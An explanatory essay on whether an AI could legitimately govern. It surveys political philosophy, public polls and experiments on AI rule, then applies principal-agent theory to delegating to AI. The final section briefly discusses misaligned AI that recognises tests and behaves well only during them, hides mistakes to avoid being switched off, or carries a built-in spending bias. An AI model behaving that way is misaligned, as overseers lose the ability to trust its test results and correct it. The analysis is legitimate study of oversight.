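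Raz stated two further limits in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Authority covers only matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI that could choose spouses better than most people do would still have no authority over whom they marry. A democrat could say that deciding for oneself is also more important when choosing a country's basic laws, and Raz's test does not settle whether this is so. Raz also argued that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck. On his account, a perfectly aligned AI would therefore have no authority if nobody could establish that it was aligned, whereas on Arneson's account its right to rule depends on how well it actually governs.

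A citizen with a good AI adviser would make fewer mistakes when deciding for herself, so she would gain less from obeying an AI government. But her adviser could not make everyone else drive on the left or stop fishing in March. On Raz's view, an AI ruler's authority would be clearest over coordination problems like these, where a rule is useful partly because everyone follows the same one.

### Experts and bosses

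In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them any right to govern. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a doctor may be right that her patient should stop drinking, but she has no right to go to his house and pour away his wine.

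Estlund argues against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, on the principle that nobody may rule others by force unless there is a case for doing so that all qualified points of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes views that are too unreasonable to count, but a great deal of disagreement remains. A Catholic government could not justify a law to Muslims by citing the pope, even if the pope were right. Any list of the wise would face the same problem. If university graduates had extra votes, a reasonable critic could suspect that graduates shared some bias, perhaps one that nobody had yet noticed, that did more harm than their education did good.

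Estlund thinks a procedure for making laws must be more than fair, because tossing a coin is fair but would be a terrible way to make them. He defends democracy because it tends to produce better laws than a coin toss does, and because he thinks all qualified people could accept the case for it.

Most of this applies to any unelected ruler who claims power because of superior knowledge, but AI changes some of the details. An AI does not belong to a social class, but a company chose its training data and objective, and people can reasonably suspect bias in those choices. On the other hand, its record might become so good that only an unreasonable person would doubt its competence, as with a calculator's arithmetic. This could happen for questions whose answers people can check, such as where a river will flood. It is much less likely for a conflict between religious freedom and equal treatment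 at work, because reasonable people disagree about what a correct answer would be.

Estlund does allow for some authority that nobody has agreed to. If a flight attendant orders passengers to help the injured after a plane crash, a passenger who refuses to accept her authority still has to obey, because his refusal is itself wrong. An AI that directed the evacuation of a flooded city could gain authority in the same way. But the flight attendant's authority ends once the injured are safe. Someone who defends handing government to an AI as the least bad option in a dangerous world would need to show that the emergency lasts for as long as the AI rules.

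### Equality among the governed

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano bases his case for democracy on equality. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a just society advances the interests of all its members equally. He argues that its members must also be able to see that it does so, because people disagree about what equality requires, misjudge each other's interests and tend to favour their own.

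Suppose a government has to close one of two village schools. The village that loses its school may suspect favouritism even if the decision was impartial, and there is no agreed standard of equality it can use to check. But both villages can see that each of their residents has one vote. Thomas Christiano thinks that only democracy can publicly treat people as equals when they disagree about so much else. He also concludes that a majority has no authority to take the vote away from other citizens, because its authority depends on the equality that this would destroy.

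Thomas Christiano's principle requires a society to advance people's interests as well as treat them equally. A wise king's rule fails this test because he is a citizen who ranks above the others. Under an unelected AI, citizens would be equal in political power, since none of them would have any, and they could all see this. Christiano can still object that everyone has an interest in having their judgement count, and that rule by an AI would set back that interest for all of them.

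Niko Kolodny cannot give this reply as easily, because he defends democracy as a way to prevent some people from standing above others, as masters stand above servants (*Rule Over None II*, 2014; *The Pecking Order*, 2023). On his view, a citizen can complain if another person has more power than she has over the decisions that govern them both. She has no such complaint about a storm that keeps her indoors, because the storm is not her superior. If no person controlled an AI ruler, it is hard to say who would be superior to its subjects, unless the AI itself counted as someone.

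Some people would probably control an AI that governed. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar 2022) discusses COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts have used in deciding whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, an individual could do this only through legislation or the courts. Anyone who could alter the objective of an AI that ran a whole state would have far more power over their fellow citizens. Kolodny's objection would then be to those people's power, and it would apply equally if a human cabinet took its orders from a company.

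### Laws that people write for themselves

Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that people remain free under the law only if they make it themselves, and he mocked the English for thinking they were free between elections. Under less strict modern versions of this idea, citizens share in making their laws, including those they voted against, if they can argue about them in public and change them.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont criticises proposals that are meant to produce better decisions but require citizens to defer blindly to whoever makes them. She objects both to rule by experts and to letting small assemblies of citizens chosen by lot make decisions. *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* extends her argument to the algorithms that governments use in areas such as criminal justice and welfare, where decisions take effect without public deliberation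 or justification. The objection therefore applies to human decision-makers as well as machines.

The idea that citizens write their own law makes more sense as a claim about what they do together than about what each does alone, since one vote almost never decides a national election and hardly anyone reads the statutes. Lazar observes that a society creates, largely without intending to, the roles, incentives and habits that shape what its members can do and even what they want. He values collective self-determination because it makes a community less subject to structures that are not its own. An AI government could reshape such structures faster and in more detail than a ministry. Even if every change were an improvement, the people living with the changes would have had no part in making them.

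### Danaher's argument from opacity

The objections so far would apply even if everyone could follow an AI's reasoning perfectly. Danaher bases his argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) on the fact that people often cannot. In his sense of the word, an ordinary tax office can be algocratic if algorithms sort the data behind its decisions, even if no computer has seized power. He focuses on opacity, the difficulty of understanding how a system reaches its results, and sets aside the concern that algorithmic systems may gather personal data in secret.

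Danaher thinks that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as results. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, and if only procedures mattered, its verdicts could be terrible as long as it treated everyone with respect. He then adapts Estlund's account of the reasoning that leads to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Some outcomes are better than others regardless of procedure, and some people are better at identifying them, so it seems that public decisions are more likely to be legitimate if these people make them. The same reasoning supports handing decisions to software that identifies good outcomes better than any person does.

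Danaher's objection to this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithmic systems, the less people can do either.
3. Relying on such systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

A critic of the first premise might say that people need only a rough idea of what a system does. They could know that a program picks out likely tax evaders without knowing which facts it uses to identify them. Danaher replies that a state that uses force against its citizens must respect them as moral equals, so they need to be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, though not to follow every step. The premise applies to human rulers too, so a committee that decided tax cases on grounds it could not explain would also fail it.

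Danaher illustrates the second premise, which is about software, with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is room, so unrelated products end up side by side. Workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find anything unless another algorithm plans their route. He expects something similar in government for several reasons. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many programs. Machine learning systems form their own rules from data, and even their programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. New programs also depend on older ones, so someone who understands one program might still not understand what they do together.

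Reuben Binns responds in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that opacity may be a smaller problem than Danaher thinks. Many automated decisions come from fairly simple models that people can read, such as decision trees, and researchers have promising ways to explain individual results from complex ones. Language models can now also explain a decision in ordinary words and answer questions about it, and they could help many more people take part in public consultations like those in Taiwan. But a fluent explanation may not describe what led to the decision, so opacity could remain a problem even when every citizen receives clear written reasons.

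#### Why Danaher doubts resistance

Even if algorithms threaten legitimacy, Danaher doubts that it would be practical for a government to stop using them, because the technologies that collect the data are everywhere and people have largely stopped noticing them. He also doubts that stopping would be right. Tax evasion, for example, takes money from public services, and an algorithm could find connections between sets of financial records that understaffed revenue offices miss.

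Algorithms might also make procedures fairer. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated profiling can protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' prejudices. Zarsky suggests that members of a privileged majority may dislike automation because they can no longer count on officials to favour them. Danaher does not fully endorse the argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system. But he thinks a government that gave up algorithms would have to weigh what it lost against the gain in understanding and participation.

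#### Why he doubts accommodation

Danaher then considers four ways to keep people involved while still using the algorithms. One is a legal right to human review, which European data protection law already granted in some cases when he wrote. But reviewers cannot properly assess a system that no human can interpret. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and judges have to rely on the experts, and the result is epistocracy again.

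He had suggested in an earlier paper that drugs or implants could improve people's ability to take part in public decisions. He now thinks that modest improvements would bring more people up to the level of the most able humans, which might reduce the power of human experts, but that many algorithms would still be far beyond them. Another proposal is for citizens to use cameras and other devices to watch the authorities in return. This would give them evidence of what an official did, but not help them understand a decision made by a network of algorithms.

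The last proposal is to give each person an AI partner that explains the other AIs. In 2016 Danaher expected most of the benefits to go to organisations with large stores of data. He also noted that most people would need someone else to build their partner, and that in the best human-computer chess teams of the time, the human was willing to defer to the machine. Personal assistants have since become popular. Klein reports that Meta's assistant, Muse, spent weeks at the top of Apple's app charts. Its users depend on Meta for it, as Danaher would have predicted. Danaher also considers merging people's minds with the algorithms, but he thinks this is far off and might leave no individual citizens whose participation could matter.

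Danaher's most hopeful suggestion combines these. The law could restrict governments to systems that very able humans can review, and enhancement could then help everyone else keep up with the reviewers. He is not optimistic that the technology for this will arrive in time.

### Who owes the public an explanation

Mikhail Volkov argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity matters only because of the violations of rights and duties that follow from it, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. A minister who conceals her reasons wrongs the public because she owes them an account of what she did, but it is unclear whether a program can owe anyone anything. Volkov concludes that standards designed for human governments apply to algorithms with less force, and that critics of algocracy need new grounds for their objection. His paper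 criticizes one argument against algocracy but does not show that algocracy would be legitimate.

Volkov's point may also leave the objection mostly intact wherever people install and maintain the system. Those people have duties of their own, and they fail in them if they give power over a family's benefits to a program that cannot provide reasons. The point weakens the objection most when no person is responsible for the AI, but it would be odd for a ruler that owed its subjects nothing to have a right to their obedience.

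Thomas Christiano's idea of public equality suggests one account of what officials owe. He applies it mainly to legislatures, but it can be extended to the offices and courts that carry out the laws. On this account, a decision should rest on reasons that connect it to the law and the facts of the case, and the people it affects should have access to those reasons. Machine learning makes both requirements harder to meet. Suppose an employment office refuses a woman a training course because people with similar records seldom finished it. This reason supports a prediction about many applicants but provides little information about her, and if the model is opaque, she may not even learn which similarities counted. Human officials can also hide their real motives, so the reasons people get when software is used should be compared with the reasons they actually received before.

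Lazar gives a more general account. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He argues that people must use power for justified aims, but he rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone a right to it. Power must also stay within known limits and follow clear rules, and people must be able to challenge decisions and replace those who make them. Those who hold power must also have authority, which he says comes from authorisation by the people under their power, usually through democratic processes. He allows that a very important moral aim can sometimes override these requirements.

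Lazar derives a publicity requirement from this. He thinks that even a state that always acted justly could not be legitimate if it prevented citizens from finding out whether it was staying within its limits, because people cannot enforce limits on power that they cannot observe. An explanation therefore has to be good enough for a reasonably competent member of the community to tell whether the government is using its power properly. A feeling of understanding is not enough, since followers of conspiracy theories have that too. This requirement differs usefully from Danaher's, because a citizen might be able to establish that an AI had used only the permitted evidence and treated similar cases alike without being able to retrace its whole calculation.

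### Verdicts on the four cases

| View | Flawless AI nobody chose | AI elected for five years | AI elected for ever | Klein's bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arneson | Legitimate if nothing feasible would do better | Same test | Same test, counting the risk of being stuck with it | Legitimate if the gains exceed the losses |
| Raz | Authority on some matters, if people can know it is reliable | Same test | Authority lapses when it stops helping people | Wealth alone gives it no authority |
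| Estlund | No right to rule outside an emergency | Can be legitimate | Doubtful, since reasonable people could reject it | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Thomas Christiano | Not legitimate | Can be legitimate | Not legitimate once people lose their votes | Not legitimate |
| Kolodny | Depends on whether some people control it | Can be legitimate if voters have equal influence | Depends on who controls it later | Depends on who controls the AI |
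| Shared authorship | Not self-rule | Self-rule if people can still argue with it and replace it | Self-rule on election day only | Not self-rule |
| Danaher | Legitimacy suffers if people cannot take part or understand | Legitimacy suffers if they cannot understand | Same problem, with less participation | Legitimacy suffers on both counts |
| Lazar | Lacks authority | Can be legitimate if it explains itself and stays within its limits | Lacks accountability | Lacks accountability |

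These verdicts are applications of the theories, since most of them were written with human governments in mind.

Calling the AI that nobody chose "flawless" could mean that its policies are flawless, or that its moral judgement is too. If Estlund or Thomas Christiano is right, ruling people without a mandate is itself a serious flaw, and an AI with perfect moral judgement would know this. Outside an emergency, it would offer advice or perhaps stand for election instead. So on their views, the AI in this case must have flawless policies but be mistaken about its right to impose them. On Arneson's view, it would not be mistaken about that right.

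An election removes most of the objections to an AI ruling for a fixed term. Its claim to office would come from the voters, so nobody would have to accept that it was wiser than they were, and people who opposed it could try to replace it five years later. Voters would still need real alternatives and enough understanding of what the AI had done to judge whether it deserved another term. If every credible candidate ran on the same company's model, the voters would choose the president but the company would keep much of the power. For Arneson, the election in itself adds nothing to the AI's claim to rule, so he would have to say that an unelected AI that would govern better had a stronger claim than the winner.

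If an AI's term never ends, the question is whether people can consent once to being governed for ever. Thomas Hobbes thought they could. In *Leviathan* (1651), subjects authorise a sovereign and may not later change their minds. But Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A country's population also changes, and within a century almost everyone living under the AI would have been born after the vote. Constitutions also bind people who never voted on them, but later generations can usually amend them. American Supreme Court justices can serve for life, but Congress can remove them and they eventually die, while an AI might never die. On Raz's view, an AI would lose its authority as soon as people no longer did better by following it, but if it still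 controlled the police, they might have no peaceful way to end its rule.

Klein is inclined to think that human control depends on human understanding, and he worries about a world in which only machines can follow the most advanced knowledge. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, quotes Klein's conclusion that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". Fondacaro disagrees that control requires such understanding, because most people do not understand the physics of an MRI scanner, yet society controls scanners through licensing, liability and professional rules. He thinks people's sense of autonomy depends more on having a real voice at work, in schools and in public institutions than on whether any human can follow the latest mathematics.

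Fondacaro is right that a society can control things most of its members do not understand. But a regulator can withdraw a scanner's licence, and some engineers understand how it works. Under Klein's bargain, people give up control for good, so no regulator could withdraw the AI's authority, and no engineer would understand the AI if it moved as far ahead as he imagines. A person could therefore accept everything Fondacaro says about institutions and still refuse to press the button, so that those institutions keep their power.

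Klein's China example is also revealing because an American who would refuse to depend for ever on a rich and friendly foreign power objects to losing control, whoever gains it. If an AI took China's place, its decisions would be harder to understand, and people may not feel the resentment they would feel under other people's rule, but they would still have no vote.

Klein does not expect anyone to offer people such a button. He thinks it more likely that companies and governments will give up control through many small decisions, each of which looks sensible at the time. There would then be no vote for the bargain, and the AI's right to rule would have to rest on its results alone, as it does for the AI that nobody chose.

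## What the public says about being governed by AI

Philosophers don't need to survey the public to work out whether an AI would have the right to rule. But a government also needs perceived legitimacy, meaning that people believe it is rightful, because it can't afford enough police to make everyone pay their taxes. Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that those who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, even after he accounted for their fear of punishment.

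The belief that a government has the right to decide matters most among people who lose out from its decisions. A village that did not want a wind farm may put up with one if it thinks the government chose the site properly. If it thinks the government had no right to choose, it may sue, block the road or support a party that promises to abolish the system. An AI-run government that half the country rejected would probably need more force to govern than one that most people accepted.

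Perceived legitimacy does not settle the right to rule, though. Many of Louis XIV's subjects believed God had chosen him, but their belief did not make it true. An AI government could also help create the belief that it was rightful, because it could talk to every citizen. *How the World Lives with AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation that studies public views on AI, reports that 44.5% of people in CIP's surveys said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, while only 4.8% felt less certain. Polling also cannot replace voting, because someone who tells an interviewer that she "somewhat supports" a proposal has not authorised it.

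### A poll of young American voters

In late 2025, 41% of likely American voters under 40 said they would support giving an AI system control over most public policy, while 49% opposed it and 10% were not sure. The polling company Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,496 of them by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 36% also said they would let an AI determine people's rights, including freedom of speech and religion, and 35% would let one control the world's largest armed forces to reduce deaths from war. For each proposal, 56% were opposed.

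Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) prints the full preamble to the main question. Respondents were first told that AI had made significant advances and that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of" their officials, agencies and politicians. They were then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system "control the majority of public policy decisions".

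This preamble gives respondents a reason to agree but none to disagree. A more balanced one might have added that voters can dismiss politicians, or that a private company would probably build the AI. The condition about improvement also lets respondents imagine any AI they like, even a faultless one. They did not learn who would set its objective or whether voters could take the power back, so the 41% may include people who imagined something like Scott Alexander's Claude 10, with a fixed term and a congress alongside it.

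Nobody can say how much of the support came from the preamble, because Rasmussen Reports did not ask a comparison group the question without it. Readers of the news coverage may not have known about the preamble, because The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question from "If AI continues to improve" onwards and left out the sentence about unhappy Americans.

Americans sound much more worried in a poll with very different wording. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of 1,004 registered voters surveyed between 28 February and 2 March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. "Take control" suggests a seizure of power, whereas the Rasmussen question describes a lawful transfer. A person could consistently fear a machine that seized power and support one that a legislature had appointed. The Fox News sample also included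 older voters, so wording alone may not explain the contrast.

### European surveys since 2019

In January 2019, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in western Europe, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) described this as a preference for AI over politicians, which is a stronger claim, because someone can favour letting an AI make some important decisions without preferring it to politicians.

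Two years later the figure seemed to have doubled. IE University announced that half of Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots, based on a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries. In the survey, 51% of Europeans but only 31% of Britons were in favour. Support reached 75% in China, while 60% of Americans were opposed. According to NBC Washington, the question was about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. An AI that held some of the seats could still lose every vote to the human members, so this was a much smaller change than the headline implied.

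Apolitical reports that 34% of young Europeans in IE University's 2024 survey said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf. Far more people were comfortable with AI helping job seekers (79%) or managing city traffic (77%). IE's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), which surveyed 3,010 adults in ten countries in October 2025, found that 90.3% would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. A boss has some of a government's power over people, but employees can quit more easily than citizens can leave a country.

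These surveys can't show a trend because IE changed the question each time, asking first about important decisions, then parliamentary seats, then an app, then a boss. The apparent doubling of support between 2019 and 2021 and its collapse by 2025 may not reflect a change in opinion.

In a 2026 survey by the recruitment site SuperJob, 55% of economically active Russians viewed replacing officials altogether with AI positively and 45% negatively, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Каждый второй россиянин готов заменить чиновников искусственным интеллектом* (2026), which does not give the sample size. A similar share, 54%, favoured replacing some members of parliament with algorithms that analyse voters' data. Support for replacing officials was higher among Russians aged 45 and over (63%) than among those under 35 (50%). In the American poll, by contrast, support for AI control of policy fell from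 about half of voters under 30 to 27% of those aged 35 to 39, so young people do not seem to be more in favour of AI rule everywhere. Russians who prefer an algorithm are also comparing it with a very different parliament from Sweden's or Britain's.

### Trusting a chatbot and wanting it to decide

CIP's Global Dialogues are surveys about AI, each covering about a thousand people in around 70 countries. In the 2025 rounds, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots. But CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that the question was about how far people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. A user may trust a chatbot to explain her tenancy agreement honestly and still not want it to write the housing law. A chatbot she uses for herself also doesn't have to weigh her interests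 against her landlord's, as her representative does.

In 2025, 37% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and 36.6% agreed in a round published in 2026. CIP wrote that the global public "consistently reported" this view in the earlier rounds, although most participants did not agree with it.

The 2026 round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, also asked how people would like their communities to make decisions. CIP found that only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, so at least nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better still did not choose that option. Almost half (49.7%) wanted an AI to help them understand the issues but wanted to decide for themselves. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never set the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said the same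 of criminal sentences. Most of these people therefore object to something other than mistakes. One explanation many participants accepted was that humans should decide because the decisions affect humans and not the AI.

Only 3.7% of respondents wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, but only 8.4% wanted another human to do so, which is how representative democracy works. The question therefore measured a wish for a direct say at least as much as an aversion to machines. People may also feel differently about a national budget than about a local park, since few have the time to decide hundreds of tax questions themselves.

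Some participants would already let AI do part of a citizen's work. About a quarter (26.6%) would let it represent their arguments, and 9.5% would be comfortable with it attending a meeting in their place. A third preferred a quick answer from an AI applying existing rules to a longer meeting in person.

CIP recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 2026 participants were more urban and more active online than most people, and 67% were under 35. CIP says the 2026 round was not a nationally representative poll, though it had described its 2025 participants as a representative sample of the globe.

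### Confidence in governments that use AI

In its 2025 Trust Survey, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a score of 6 or more as confidence. On average across the member countries, 35% of people were confident in none of the six outcomes, and 22% in five or six.

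More people expected AI to make government efficient than fair. While 43% were confident that services would suit individuals better and 42% that costs would fall, only 35% expected fair and unbiased treatment, 34% expected openness about where AI was used, and 32% expected personal data to be protected. Just 37% were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas, though this figure doesn't show how many people want them to.

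Nobody in the OECD survey had to choose between AI and politicians. People could give a low score because they distrusted the technology, distrusted the agencies that would use it, or knew little about either. Up to a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or said they did not know.

### Experiments that change who decides

In polls like these, respondents have to imagine the AI. An experiment can describe the same decision to several groups and change only who makes it. In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave 572 members of a German volunteer panel one of three texts about the European Union's annual budget, each with the same pie chart of the spending. One group read that EU politicians decided the budget by themselves. Another read that an AI system decided it alone, using all available data to deliver optimal results. The third read that the AI made suggestions, which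 politicians then passed.

People rated the AI acting alone below the politicians on every measure. On a five-point scale, the gap was about half a point for whether citizens had a voice, even though the politicians scored only 1.9 on that measure. The gap was about a third of a point for whether the process was fair and appropriate and for whether people accepted the decision. Starke and Lünich had expected people to be more confident that the AI's budget would achieve its goals, but they were less confident.

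When the AI's suggestions needed politicians' approval, most of the penalty disappeared. Ratings for fairness, acceptance and achieving goals were not detectably different from those for politicians alone, although people still felt they had less of a voice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, makes the same distinction between AI that supports human decisions and AI that replaces them. It also describes a 2024 survey in Portugal, which found that transparency and strong regulation were the most important sources of trust in AI in public administration.

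The panel was not representative of Germany, and it answered years before most people had talked to a chatbot. In a larger follow-up, *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines, using quotas to match the population's age, sex and education. In one version an AI proposed sites, using data that included local acceptance, and in the other a council of citizens did. A human regulator gave final approval in both. Respondents rated the citizens' council slightly higher for giving people a voice, but their ratings of fairness and of the outcome did not detectably differ. Presenting energy as a matter of national security did not noticeably change the comparison.

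This is a fairly good result for AI, since a citizens' council is designed to give ordinary people a say. But the two versions differed both in whether there was an AI and in how citizens took part, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of AI. It also did not test a version in which AI decided alone. The paper appeared in 2026, but respondents answered in the summer of 2022. In a separate representative survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions.

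Other experiments have produced conflicting results about fairness. Lünich and colleagues list some in which people judged algorithms fairer than humans, some in which they judged humans fairer, and some that found no difference. In one study, people saw AI at the American tax authority as more competent but human decisions as more sincere and benevolent. The evidence about mistakes is also mixed. One experiment found that human errors damaged legitimacy more than algorithmic ones, while other research shows that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after it makes a poor choice.

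Because people value having a human in the process, governments have an incentive to add human approval even if it is only a formality. Respondents in these experiments read that politicians or a regulator had to approve the AI's proposal, and they had to trust that the approval was meaningful. If a signature is enough to restore perceived legitimacy, a government could gain it with officials who sign whatever the system produces. Albania's promise of human approval for Diella's tenders might reassure the public long before anyone knew how carefully officials were reading them.

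A different use of AI may help people accept decisions they dislike. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display shows these experiences next to predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, all participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. The AI collected and presented testimony but did not make any decisions. Hearing from neighbours with opposing views at a town meeting might help as much, but a meeting could not interview thousands of people.

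### Faith in AI or distrust of politicians

Pollsters have tended to attribute support for AI rule to disappointment with humans. In 2019 Diego Rubio, who directed the IE centre that ran the survey, said that the support probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute explained the American poll in a similar way, saying that many young people think institutions are so broken that AI could hardly make things worse. Some of the Russians who favoured replacing officials wrote that AI does not take bribes or get tired. An opponent replied that other people with access to the settings would take the officials' place.

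In the United States, support was higher among voters who liked the president than among those who disliked him, the opposite of what we would expect if support came simply from anger at the people in power. Strong and moderate support in Rasmussen Reports' breakdown add up to 57% among voters who strongly approved of Donald Trump and 24% among those who strongly disapproved. Conservatives were about twice as likely as liberals to be in favour, at 55% against 28%.

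The explanation could still be right. A voter can admire Trump and despise Congress, and the question proposed taking power from lawmakers. Some respondents may also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Half of the conservatives said they would let an AI determine Americans' constitutional rights, even though conservatives usually want to preserve the Constitution.

The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. This doesn't necessarily add to the evidence against the distrust explanation, because the OECD asked about government agencies' use of AI. Someone who thinks officials are corrupt could reasonably expect them to misuse AI and also want AI to replace them.

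Faith in AI does not explain the results well either. In IE's 2019 survey, 70% wanted strong measures to limit automation. This group may not have overlapped with the 25% who favoured AI decisions, but the public as a whole was not enthusiastic about the technology. In CIP's 2025 rounds, 55% trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them, so a poll that named the company behind the governing AI might find much less support than one that mentioned only "an advanced AI system". In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 78.4% of 1,000 American adults felt they had little or no say in how AI is developed and regulated.

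A better experiment could separate the two motives by asking some respondents about replacing politicians with an AI, and others about replacing them with a panel of judges or an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. If people who distrust politicians welcomed all of these about equally, they would mainly want the politicians gone, whereas if they welcomed only the AI, they would have to see something special in it. Researchers could also show the preamble about unhappy Americans to only half the respondents, or vary how well the AI had performed in earlier trials.

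It would also help to question the same people before and after a change of government. Someone who wanted AI rule because she hated the ruling party might lose interest when her own side won. If her country had irreversibly handed power to an AI while she was angry, it would still have an AI government after she changed her mind.

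## Delegation to an agent that knows more than its principal

The people who govern a democracy hold power that others have delegated to them, so a voter who regrets her choice of government can help replace it at the next election. The political scientist Kaare Strøm (2000) described parliamentary democracy as a chain of four delegations. Voters choose members of parliament, parliament chooses a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet puts a minister in charge of each department, and ministers instruct civil servants. Those who receive power are accountable to those who delegated it. A citizen with a grievance against a tax office can complain to her member of parliament, who can question the minister, who can discipline the officials.

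When an AI system joins the bottom of this chain, it is usually supplied by a company under contract to a ministry. The company trains the system, and officials then write instructions for the particular job. The system's behaviour therefore depends partly on the ministry and partly on the company, which also has to satisfy shareholders, other customers and its home government. The ministry may also come to depend on the company. In an AI-run government, the system would replace ministers and most officials, so parliament would be its direct principal. The company would still be an intermediary between them unless the state built the system itself.

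The public's intentions can get lost at each link in the chain of delegation. Suppose parliament votes money for schools in poor areas. The minister favours marginal constituencies, the officials favour schools whose paperwork is in order, and the software is biased towards schools with plenty of data. The money may end up far from where parliament intended, even though nobody disobeyed an order.

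### Hidden information and hidden action

A principal who delegates to a better-informed agent faces two problems. Suppose parliament asks an agency to protect a valley from floods. The agency knows more than parliament about how high the river will rise, so it can exaggerate the danger to get a larger budget. This is called hidden information. Parliament also can't see whether the agency's engineers inspected the embankments, so if the valley floods, parliament can't tell whether they were careless or the rain was just very heavy. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard.

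Monitoring helps with both, even when it is imperfect. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) worked out when imperfect information improves on judging an agent by results alone. For example, an inspection logbook is worth reading if it reveals something about the engineers' work that the flood does not. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways legislators monitor agencies. In "police patrols" they look for problems themselves, and with "fire alarms" they wait for the people affected to complain. Albania's plan to review a tender by hand when a bidder objects is a fire alarm, which takes little effort but misses any harm that nobody notices.

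A principal can also dismiss a bad agent, and the threat of dismissal makes other agents behave. People can remove an AI system too, at least while they can still switch it off, although the replacement may have the same fault if the supplier trained it in the same way. The threat is harder to use on AI because it has no effect on a system that does not care whether it keeps running, and it gives one that does care a reason to hide its mistakes.

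AI systems are easier to monitor than people in one respect. An auditor can give the same system ten thousand invented flood reports, changing one fact at a time, whereas a civil servant would soon notice the test. *Friend or Foe* (2025), which models a designer who does not know whether an AI wants to help or to harm, describes a 2024 result by Chen and colleagues. If the AI has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough tests, the principal does as well as if there were no misalignment problem. A misaligned system is either caught eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. This argument fails if the system can recognise a test, because it can then behave well only during tests.

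### How much discretion to give

Bonuses and promotions have no obvious influence on an AI system, so its principal has to rely more on limiting which decisions the system may make. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1977 for principals who cannot use payments to influence the agent. In the simplest version of his model, the agent chooses a single policy and has a single bias.

Suppose parliament must choose a level of spending on flood defences, from 0 for none to 1 for the largest programme on offer. The right level depends on rainfall, soils and the shape of the river. Parliament knows only that every level is equally likely to be right, while an AI system knows which one is. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so spending 0.8 when 0.6 was right gives a loss of 0.04, and doubling the mistake quadruples the loss. The AI is misaligned in that it always prefers to spend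 more than the right level by a fixed bias, b.

If parliament decides alone, it should choose 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates the decision completely, the AI overspends by its bias, b, every time, and the loss is b². With a bias of 0.2, the loss is 0.040, less than half the loss from deciding alone. Full delegation is better than deciding alone whenever b is below about 0.29.

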